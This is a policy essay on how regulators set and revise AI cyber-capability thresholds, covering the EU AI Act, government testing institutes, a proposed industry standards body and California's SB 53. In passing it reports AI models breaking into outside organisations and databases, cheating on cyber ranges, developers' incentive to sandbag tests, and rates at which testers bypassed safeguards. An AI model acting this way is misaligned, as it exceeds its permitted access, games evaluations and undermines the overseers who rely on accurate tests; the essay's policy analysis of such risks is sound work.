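Delta can do everything in July that it could in January, but its developer could stop monitoring for misuse, or publish the weights, because a competitor had released a better model. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that models will drop below the threshold, and call lowering it "counter-intuitive" because capabilities keep improving. Their position follows from the EU's relative definition but poorly suits a law concerned with danger.

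According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking as of July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available as open weights in November and matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading model from June, on three of AISI's new ranges. If a threshold stopped covering models once they were about six months behind, many of these abilities would therefore no longer be regulated at roughly the time they became available without safeguards.

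Letting the threshold rise makes some sense. If it never did, the number of regulated models would keep growing, and regulators would spend much of their time on models far from the frontier. Restricting one more model also achieves little if anyone can already download similar ones. These are reasons to lighten the duties for such models, but they don't show that the models have become safe. A better rule would use the relative threshold only to bring new models under regulation. A model would then stay covered until the regulator had evidence that its abilities no longer posed a serious risk.

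### When to relax or tighten an absolute threshold

A given level of ability can become more or less dangerous, so an absolute threshold sometimes needs to move. Better defences are the main reason to relax one. Suppose a model at the threshold would add $2 billion of damage a year, and the limit is $1 billion. If faster repairs and better login security halve the attacker's chance of success at each of two stages of an attack, the damage falls to a quarter, or $0.5 billion. The regulator could then allow a more capable model on the same terms. AISI expects AI to help bring major improvements in defence.

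The regulator would need evidence that defences had improved for the targets most at risk, which an average could hide. Large banks, for example, may fix a flaw within days while hospitals take months. There is little sign so far that defenders are far enough ahead to justify relaxing cyber thresholds. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress was changing the risks for every organisation. It also called on organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

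The case for tightening a threshold is that a model can become more dangerous after release. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that risks shift when people train a model further, give it new tools or use it in a new setting. Cheaper computing has a similar effect. If tokens became ten times cheaper, attackers could buy a billion per attempt for what 100 million cost before, and a test with the original token limit would understate what they could do. Raising the test's token budget as attackers can afford more would keep the threshold tied to the same danger.

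Before lowering a pass mark, a regulator should retest some older models with the latest tools to see whether the tools make them more capable, and by how much. Tightening the threshold works only if someone can still control the model. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but new rules don't affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The threshold for publishing weights should therefore be stricter from the start, to allow for improvements that others will make later.

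Regulators will make these decisions more consistently if they write down why they chose the original threshold. They could list assumptions such as the typical time to repair a flaw or the cost of an attack, and reopen the decision when one turns out to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models need institutions able to maintain them. Critics cited in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) similarly fault company frameworks for having no clear process for regular updates.

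### Changing the duties

Sometimes the threshold is in the right place but the safeguards are inadequate. For Astra, OpenAI kept its existing Critical threshold and strengthened the accompanying safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it judged higher-risk.

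A regulator could require results like these instead of specific safeguards, and make the requirement stricter as methods improve. It would have to specify how hard testers must try to get past the safeguards. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring may catch a persistent user, but a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how well safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker.

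Changing the duties is often less disruptive than moving the threshold, because companies keep the same classification and the regulator can treat open and closed models differently. It is also an easy way to weaken a rule without attracting attention. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause but kept its thresholds for biology and AI research. The public should get the same notice and explanation when duties are weakened as when a threshold is raised.

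### Schedules, triggers and early warnings

With a fixed schedule, companies know when the rules might change and regulators can't put off a review. But it also causes delay. If reviews happen every six months, a new development waits three months on average for the next one, and the decision takes more time after that. In July 2026, just before an August 1 deadline for new American testing standards, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were outgrowing cyber benchmarks. Six days after the deadline, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

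Some events can trigger a review sooner than a fixed schedule would, such as a model completing a range for the first time, a leak of test questions or a serious incident. The saturation rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose could trigger work on a new test. A substantial update to an existing model should also count, since Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April but did in May under the same name. Event triggers depend on companies reporting promptly, and companies have some control over the timing, so a fixed schedule is still useful as a backup.

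The third option is a warning level below the main threshold. Crossing it might oblige a company to test more often and prepare safeguards, without delaying release. Pistillo proposes basing such levels on precursory capabilities, the component skills that a model needs before it can do the dangerous task as a whole. The distance between the warning level and the threshold should depend on how long people need to prepare:

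distance = rate of progress × time needed

To leave six months to prepare, the warning level would have to be about 8 points below the threshold at Anthropic's 2024 pace of improvement, and 22 points below it at the pace that led to Mythos Preview. A gap that was adequate two years ago may therefore be far too small now.

Partial results can provide the warning. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones in February, so a warning level set at half the steps would have given two months' notice of the first completion. A good level is easy to pick in hindsight, though. Counting only completed runs on Zero Energy would have given no notice, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed none and GPT-6 Astra completed every run.

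Tests with several grades of difficulty should help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a test of finding unknown flaws in real systems:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the grades don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. If a regulator set a threshold at the first Elite success and used Hard challenges as the warning, a model might solve an Elite challenge before it had mastered the Hard ones. The regulator should work out the order of difficulty from models' results, as adaptive testing does.

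### How much notice companies need

Frequent changes make it harder for companies to obey the law. A developer may start training a model that falls below the threshold, spend months and a great deal of money on it, and then see the regulator lower the threshold before release. Investors and customers face the same uncertainty, and a court may be reluctant to punish a company for failing to meet a requirement that had just changed.

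The method should be predictable even when the numbers change. If developers are to test their own models, Hobbhahn and colleagues want regulators to publish any new test instructions, ideally with working code in an open-source tool. Publishing these conflicts with keeping the questions hidden. A regulator could instead publish a practice version linked to the official test, so that developers could estimate their score without seeing the real questions.

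The notice a regulator should give depends on the change. New test questions need little or none if the regulator publishes evidence that they keep the standard the same. Lowering the threshold would normally require several months' notice, and models already on sale would need time to comply. In an emergency, such as the discovery that a released model can break into hospital networks, the regulator should be able to act at once. An emergency order could expire after a few months unless the regulator justified it in a full review, so that companies would not be permanently bound by a hasty decision.

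## What can the EU AI Office decide, and should it hold the role?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can revise a compute threshold, add benchmarks to it, test models itself and, in an emergency, keep a model off the market. The AI Office does most of this work. It is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency, and under the legal definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any reference to the Office means the Commission. The Office is independent of AI companies but not of politicians, because its staff answer to commissioners who also look after trade and industry.

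### How the law classifies a model

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with less compute can still qualify in principle, but the article doesn't name a benchmark or a score, so the developer has no official way to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold.

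Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, describes the compute figure as an initial threshold that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. These benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The ones in the Joint Research Centre's proposal probably predict generality and capabilities well, but there is much less evidence that they predict risk.

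Under the recital, developers must count the compute from everything they do to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. This count is broader than the one Heim and Koessler recommended and should cover reasoning training, but it leaves out the compute a model uses at run time.

For the second route, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

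- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

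The annex gives these criteria no weights. A high score on a hacking benchmark could therefore support a designation without settling it, and a very popular model with ordinary abilities might qualify because of its impact. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), published by the Joint Research Centre, examines the use of popularity as a criterion.

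### Following one model through the process

Suppose a developer plans a model called Linden, with this compute budget:

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Reasoning training | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Linden's pretraining alone is well below the threshold, but its three training stages together exceed it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. If the developer planned all three stages from the start, the two weeks could begin before training does.

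The developer can argue in its notification that Linden is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it has to prove this. If the Commission isn't convinced, Linden counts as a systemic-risk model and goes on a public list. The developer must then assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

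Now suppose the developer skips the synthetic data, so that the total is only 9 × 10²⁴, and Linden turns out to be exceptionally good at hacking. The presumption no longer applies, and the developer sends no notification. The Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts who advise the Office, might notice the problem. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the process would then go roughly as follows:

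1. With the support of a third of its members, the panel asks the Commission to request information from the developer. The Office can refuse.
2. By a simple majority, the panel issues a "qualified alert", which explains why it suspects that Linden meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, and may then demand documents or test Linden.
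4. The Commission may designate Linden as a systemic-risk model, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it doesn't have to. It can also designate a model without an alert. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. This is a sensible way to prevent endless appeals, and it also means that the rules would not automatically stop applying to Linden when a competitor released a better model.

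To test Linden, the Office would first have to consult the Board. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, from July 2026, sets the detailed rules. Under it, the Commission can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests, which should help keep hidden questions secret. METR had much weaker rights when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI had to approve METR's report.

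If the developer refuses access or breaks its other duties, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

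Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales, so a large developer might decide that an early release is worth the risk of a fine. The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is probably a better deterrent. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a release before opening formal proceedings. But it can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, so a high score on a dangerous-capability test would not be enough by itself.

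### Who can change the threshold

The Commission can change the compute figure or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a law it adopts itself within limits set by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. It must first consult experts chosen by the member states. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either institution blocks the act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time.

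In practice, blocking an act would be difficult. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those who vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Both must also accept or reject the act as a whole. These rules give the Commission a good deal of control over details such as the choice of reference model.

The procedure is too slow for the pace of AI. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended updating the benchmarks every six months. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months for scrutiny, each set of benchmarks would take effect just as its replacement was due. The Commission might avoid this by setting the scoring method and the standard in a delegated act and letting the Office replace the questions. That seems reasonable if the new questions are equivalent to the old ones, but a company newly above the threshold could argue in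 court that the Office had changed the law without the required scrutiny.

A delegated act also can't change what the threshold is for, because Article 97 doesn't let the Commission amend the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. The Office therefore can't replace the relative threshold with an absolute one, such as the ability to break into a defended network, without new legislation.

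For now, the compute figure partly makes up for this. As long as it stays at 10²⁵, an older model above it still falls under the presumption, however far the leading models have moved ahead. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶, models between the two figures would no longer fall under the presumption, even if some were dangerous.

The legal texts don't settle whether the 10²⁵ threshold should be raised or lowered. In a 2025 Q&A, the European Commission describes the aim as continuing to "single out the most advanced models", which suggests raising it as training runs grow. But the recital also mentions better algorithms as a reason to adjust it, which suggests lowering it. The Q&A adds that the Commission could introduce further thresholds alongside the existing one. Keeping 10²⁵ and adding a benchmark threshold for smaller models would mostly avoid the choice between raising and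 lowering it, although the number of models covered would keep growing.

In their publications, the leading developers mostly favour measuring capability, and most base their own thresholds on it. But if the EU replaced the compute threshold with benchmarks, rather than using both, duties that can now start with training would have to wait until there was a model to test. Companies that object to compute thresholds should explain what would trigger those early duties instead.

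### How much risk is too much?

If Linden is classified as a systemic-risk model, the Act requires its developer to assess and reduce the risk, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the model is too dangerous to release. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

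Under the Code, a signatory divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company itself chooses where the tiers lie. It must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable.

This is stricter than the purely voluntary frameworks in one respect, because signatories have to address cyberattacks and can't drop the whole category, as Anthropic did in its own policy. But while the EU has a common threshold for which companies must assess their risks, each company sets its own threshold for how much risk is too much, and these can differ greatly. One company might treat any completion of The Last Ones as unacceptable without extra safeguards, while another might not do so until a model can break into Zero Energy. Both could follow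 the Code's procedure and reach opposite decisions about models with the same abilities.

The Office can challenge a company's choice. It could find the justification inadequate, demand more safeguards and eventually restrict the model. But it would do this one company at a time, after each had set its own limit, and the first few cases could take a long time.

It would be better for the Office to publish minimum tiers in advance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is something of a precedent. It is a detailed report on how companies should divide responsibility for risk, covering four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and including a checklist. A similar document on risk tiers could state, for example, that a model able to complete a particular cyber range needs certain safeguards. It would not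 be binding, so companies could depart from it, but they would have to explain why. The Office could also publish it much faster than a delegated act.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The official text of the Act, as amended up to 27 July, still has the 10²⁵ figure and no named benchmark. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change Articles 51 and 52. They mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, until December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

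The Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it talks to a company's staff about the company's practices, and to use formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. It moved to formal powers fairly quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

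Some of the questions concerned the Hugging Face breach and another incident last summer, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations as early as that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

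Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before release, and OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during a test. This matters for capability thresholds because, if the exemption applies, a model could become dangerous inside a company while the Office has no clear power to intervene, even though the company may have had to notify the Office about the same model months earlier.

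The scientific panel is also new. The Commission appointed its members on 1 June, and a special meeting on 9 October covered loss of control, monitoring and AI that improves itself. Under Article 68, the panel's tasks include helping to develop benchmarks, which it is well qualified to do. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the benchmark proposal for the Joint Research Centre, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler. The Office has also sought outside help through a tender, which Uuk covered in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

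### A legal mandate and no product to sell

The Office has a good claim to set the EU's thresholds because elected legislators gave the Commission that task and kept the right to overrule it. No AI company or testing institute has a comparable mandate. However, the mandate is much clearer for classifying models than for deciding how much risk the public should accept. Parliament and the Council never gave the Commission a figure for tolerable risk, or even a method for choosing one. If the Office started to set such limits through guidance, it would be making a major political decision with less scrutiny than a change to the compute threshold requires.

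Another advantage is its power to get information from developers. METR could publish only a redacted version of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Commission could demand the full version and fine the company for refusing. It could also compare secret data from several companies, which no developer can do. These powers are new, though, and the Office has yet to show it can use them well.

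A single EU-wide threshold also saves companies from having to satisfy 27 national regulators. Any developer that wants to sell in the EU has to comply, which could influence practice elsewhere because one safety process is often easier to run than several. But a company could delay releasing a model in Europe, or not release it there at all. The threshold would then do little to protect Europeans if the model caused harm from abroad, as a model with strong hacking abilities easily could.

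Supporters can also point out that the Office doesn't sell AI models, so it has no financial reason to underestimate a risk. This is an improvement on the current system of company thresholds, but the Office isn't entirely disinterested. It promotes AI adoption as well as regulating AI, and the Commission wants European AI companies to succeed. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, a model from the French company Mistral fell just short of the threshold with GPT-4o as the reference. An official who wanted to spare such a company could choose a slightly stronger reference model and present this as a technical decision. Publishing the reasons for the choice and the results for all models near the threshold would make such favouritism much easier to spot.

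### Too few people?

The most practical objection is that the Office lacks staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in September. These people have to follow every major developer, read their safety frameworks, investigate incidents and prepare for court cases. The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but that date seems late given how quickly models improved in 2026.

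Outside experts can fill part of the gap. Sixty panel members would more than double the number of specialists available if they worked full time, but they have other jobs, and the Office pays them only for specific tasks. The Office can also hire independent evaluators, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the best evaluators gained their experience by working with AI companies.

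Choosing a threshold requires far fewer people than testing every model against it. Forty capable people could probably choose good benchmarks, especially with the panel's help. They would struggle to also build the tests, because experts needed five months to build one cyber range for the UK's institute. The staffing problem is therefore a stronger argument against relying on the Office for testing than against letting it set the threshold.

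Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such a fast-changing technology. The delegated-act procedure supports his criticism, because updates to the general rule have to wait for Parliament and the Council. The Commission can designate individual models without that wait, and the emergency power to block a release is faster still. But if it relied on individual decisions because it couldn't update the general rule in time, companies would find it harder to predict which models the rules would cover.

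### Political pressure and foreign developers

Because the Office is part of the Commission, the Commission's other political goals can affect its decisions. The United States opposes international regulation of AI, and most of the companies with the strongest models are American. According to the same New York Times report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm it might cause. A commissioner negotiating over tariffs might want to avoid classifying an important American model or fining its developer during the talks.

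The evidence so far doesn't show that the Commission has given in to American pressure. It opened an investigation into X over the Grok chatbot in January 2026, under a different law, and it has now questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice. But asking questions is easy, so a better test will be whether it restricts an American company's model or imposes a large fine when Washington objects. If the Office were a separate agency, it would be less exposed to this pressure, but it might have less political support in a dispute with a foreign government.

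Europe also relies on these developers for information. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Office can order a company to give it access to a model, but it first has to know the model exists. A developer outside Europe could keep its strongest model for internal use, and European regulators might hear about it only after an incident.

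Companies have reason to cooperate because the EU market is large and they can be fined for lying, but these incentives wouldn't necessarily reveal a model that a company has no plans to sell in Europe. In August, the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the Office had opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. Such a report may be the only warning the Office gets about a model that its developer hasn't declared.

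## Could scientific institutes, standards bodies or legislatures do it better?

The EU AI Office can force a company to hand over a model, but it has few staff and can't change the general threshold quickly. Britain and the United States have testing institutes with more hands-on experience. The largest American developers are planning their own body, which could revise its tests every few months. California can now seek fines from companies that break their own safety frameworks.

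### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce. Both test leading models before release, mostly because developers agree to it. Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share unreleased models with CAISI. According to The Next Web (2026), that left Meta as the last major developer that had not agreed to such reviews.

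Neither AISI nor CAISI can impose a capability threshold. No statute gives AISI a right to test models, and one may not come soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. CAISI has no statute either, so any administration can reorganise it, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it dropped "safety" from the centre's name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law.

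President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary system in which developers work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). It also gave four agencies, including the National Security Agency and CAISI's parent body, 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

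Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, especially because attackers could learn from them. It is much harder to justify hiding which abilities the government tests for and what happens to a model that has them.

The order's voluntary approach also didn't stop the government from taking models off the market. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The requirement froze the models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. So American officials can already stop a release in practice, but they have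 no public threshold for deciding when to do it. A threshold would protect companies as well as the public, since developers could learn in advance what would get a model blocked.

The main reason to give the institutes a larger role is that they understand the tests. AISI has built cyber ranges, caught models cheating on them and measured how much a larger token budget helps. It also has no product to sell. In December, AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's finding is better evidence than OpenAI's own assessment, but AISI published it three months after the model's release.

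Institutes can also find problems that a legal threshold misses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites CAISI tests in which DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American ones. California's law on frontier AI wouldn't have covered those models, because DeepSeek trained them with less compute than the law's threshold.

An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending developers. If it publishes damaging results or recommends a strict threshold, the developer can delay or refuse access to its next model. A legal right to test models would mostly solve this. Lawmakers could copy the EU's access rules without giving the institute any power over releases.

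But a right of access wouldn't give scientists the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. A minister who set that limit would still need someone to work out which benchmark score corresponds to it, and the institutes could do that.

### A self-regulator for frontier AI

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a new American standards body in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The model for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for. FINRA writes and enforces rules for those firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI version would work roughly as follows:

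1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from.
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release. The body and federal agencies test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. The body revises its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replaces saturated benchmarks.
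4. Sharing models is voluntary to begin with. Once the process has proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass before its developer can release it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Industry would provide most of its money, because good evaluators and large-scale tests are expensive. Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent, serving alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

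This would be much faster than the EU's procedure for updating its threshold. It could also reduce the temptation to sandbag. Hassabis expects "Frontier" status to carry prestige, which would give developers a reason to show what their models can do. That reason would probably weaken once failing the tests could shut a frontier model out of the American market.

Hassabis is much clearer about how the body would choose which models to test than about what would make one fail. His essay doesn't give a pass mark or a method for setting one, though the pass mark matters most once passing is compulsory. Models outside the frontier class would be exempt, so the body could miss specialised hacking models and lose track of dangerous older ones, as the EU could if it used a relative benchmark threshold.

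### From federal oversight to none

The idea advanced quickly at first. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the proposal was gaining support by July 21. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order also failed to win enough support inside the administration.

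Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued without the government. On September 14, CNN reported that they were in talks, and OpenAI confirmed this the next day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The table compares this plan with the July proposal. It draws on summaries of The Information's report in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) and 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026).

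| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | The companies' plan (September) |
|---|---|---|
| **Government oversight** | Federal | None |
| **Which models it covers** | Those that reach the body's benchmark thresholds | The same, but Meta and many open-model developers probably not at first |
| **Testing** | By the body, with federal agencies | Sets standards for outside tests; undecided whether to run its own |
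| **Other tasks** | Encourages good practice, could coordinate a slowdown | Rules for reporting incidents, certification of auditors |
| **Enforcement** | Voluntary, later a condition of release | Not announced |
| **Who runs it** | Board with an independent majority | Leaders and membership undecided |

The September plan leaves out the features that make FINRA effective. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules. A developer that disliked one of the Standards Authority's thresholds could presumably leave, and no government body could overrule a threshold that was too lax. Contracts between the members might make leaving harder, but the companies haven't announced any such contracts.

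Industry funding is a problem in both versions. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom have advised American government agencies on AI, compare it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. An independent majority on the board helps, but public members can acquire their own conflicts of interest.

They propose splitting the work into three parts. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, but the people who define what counts as "safe" or "tested" would receive no industry money. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would then evaluate the models. Developers would also have to sign multi-year agreements that combine funding with access to their models, including those used only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Defining standards without industry money seems affordable,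 because a small group can do it, while building and running the tests takes far more people and computing power.

The plan could also affect competition. The three companies would help define "frontier", and that definition determines which of their rivals have to pay for testing. 李 reports fears that the new body could make it harder for open-model developers to enter the market. Foreign governments may also distrust the body. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

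Nguyen and colleagues also think the science of testing is too immature for confident certificates. They would rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than one model's score on one day. That is a good reason to treat any pass as provisional, but someone still needs a threshold to decide which models require the stricter processes.

### What California's law penalises

Unlike an institute or an industry club, a legislature can turn a threshold into a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. If a company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the EU's maximum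 fines.

SB 53 makes companies' existing promises more reliable, but companies still choose their own thresholds, and the law gives them a new reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose one developer promises to pause if its model completes the Zero Energy range, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models complete the range and both companies release them anyway, only the first company has clearly broken the law.

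*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, explains why California accepted this. Legislators who act too early may lock in a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed it up as "trust but verify". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

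This was a good argument in 2025, but it is weaker now that much of the evidence has arrived. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that risks which used to be hypothetical are now documented, including models that broke into outside databases. They want California to go beyond SB 53 by building up independent evaluation and preparing for AI that improves itself. How well the law works in the meantime depends partly on decisions the state is still making, such as how detailed a framework has to be. A strict requirement for detail would solve much of the problem with vague promises.

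### Keeping a statute up to date

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to answer opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology will report each year on whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change them.

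Changing the threshold through legislation will be slow. New California laws usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A recommendation in January 2027 would normally not change the threshold until January 2028. By comparison, only eight months passed in 2026 between the first completion of The Last Ones and AISI's report that models had beaten Zero Energy.

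Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law because it "lacks updateability", and argues that agencies should be able to set standards and hold companies to them. Legislators can decide what a threshold is for and let an agency revise the number, which answers much of the common objection that legislatures are too slow and know too little about AI to set thresholds. California considered delegating in this way and decided against it, so legislative delay is partly a political choice.

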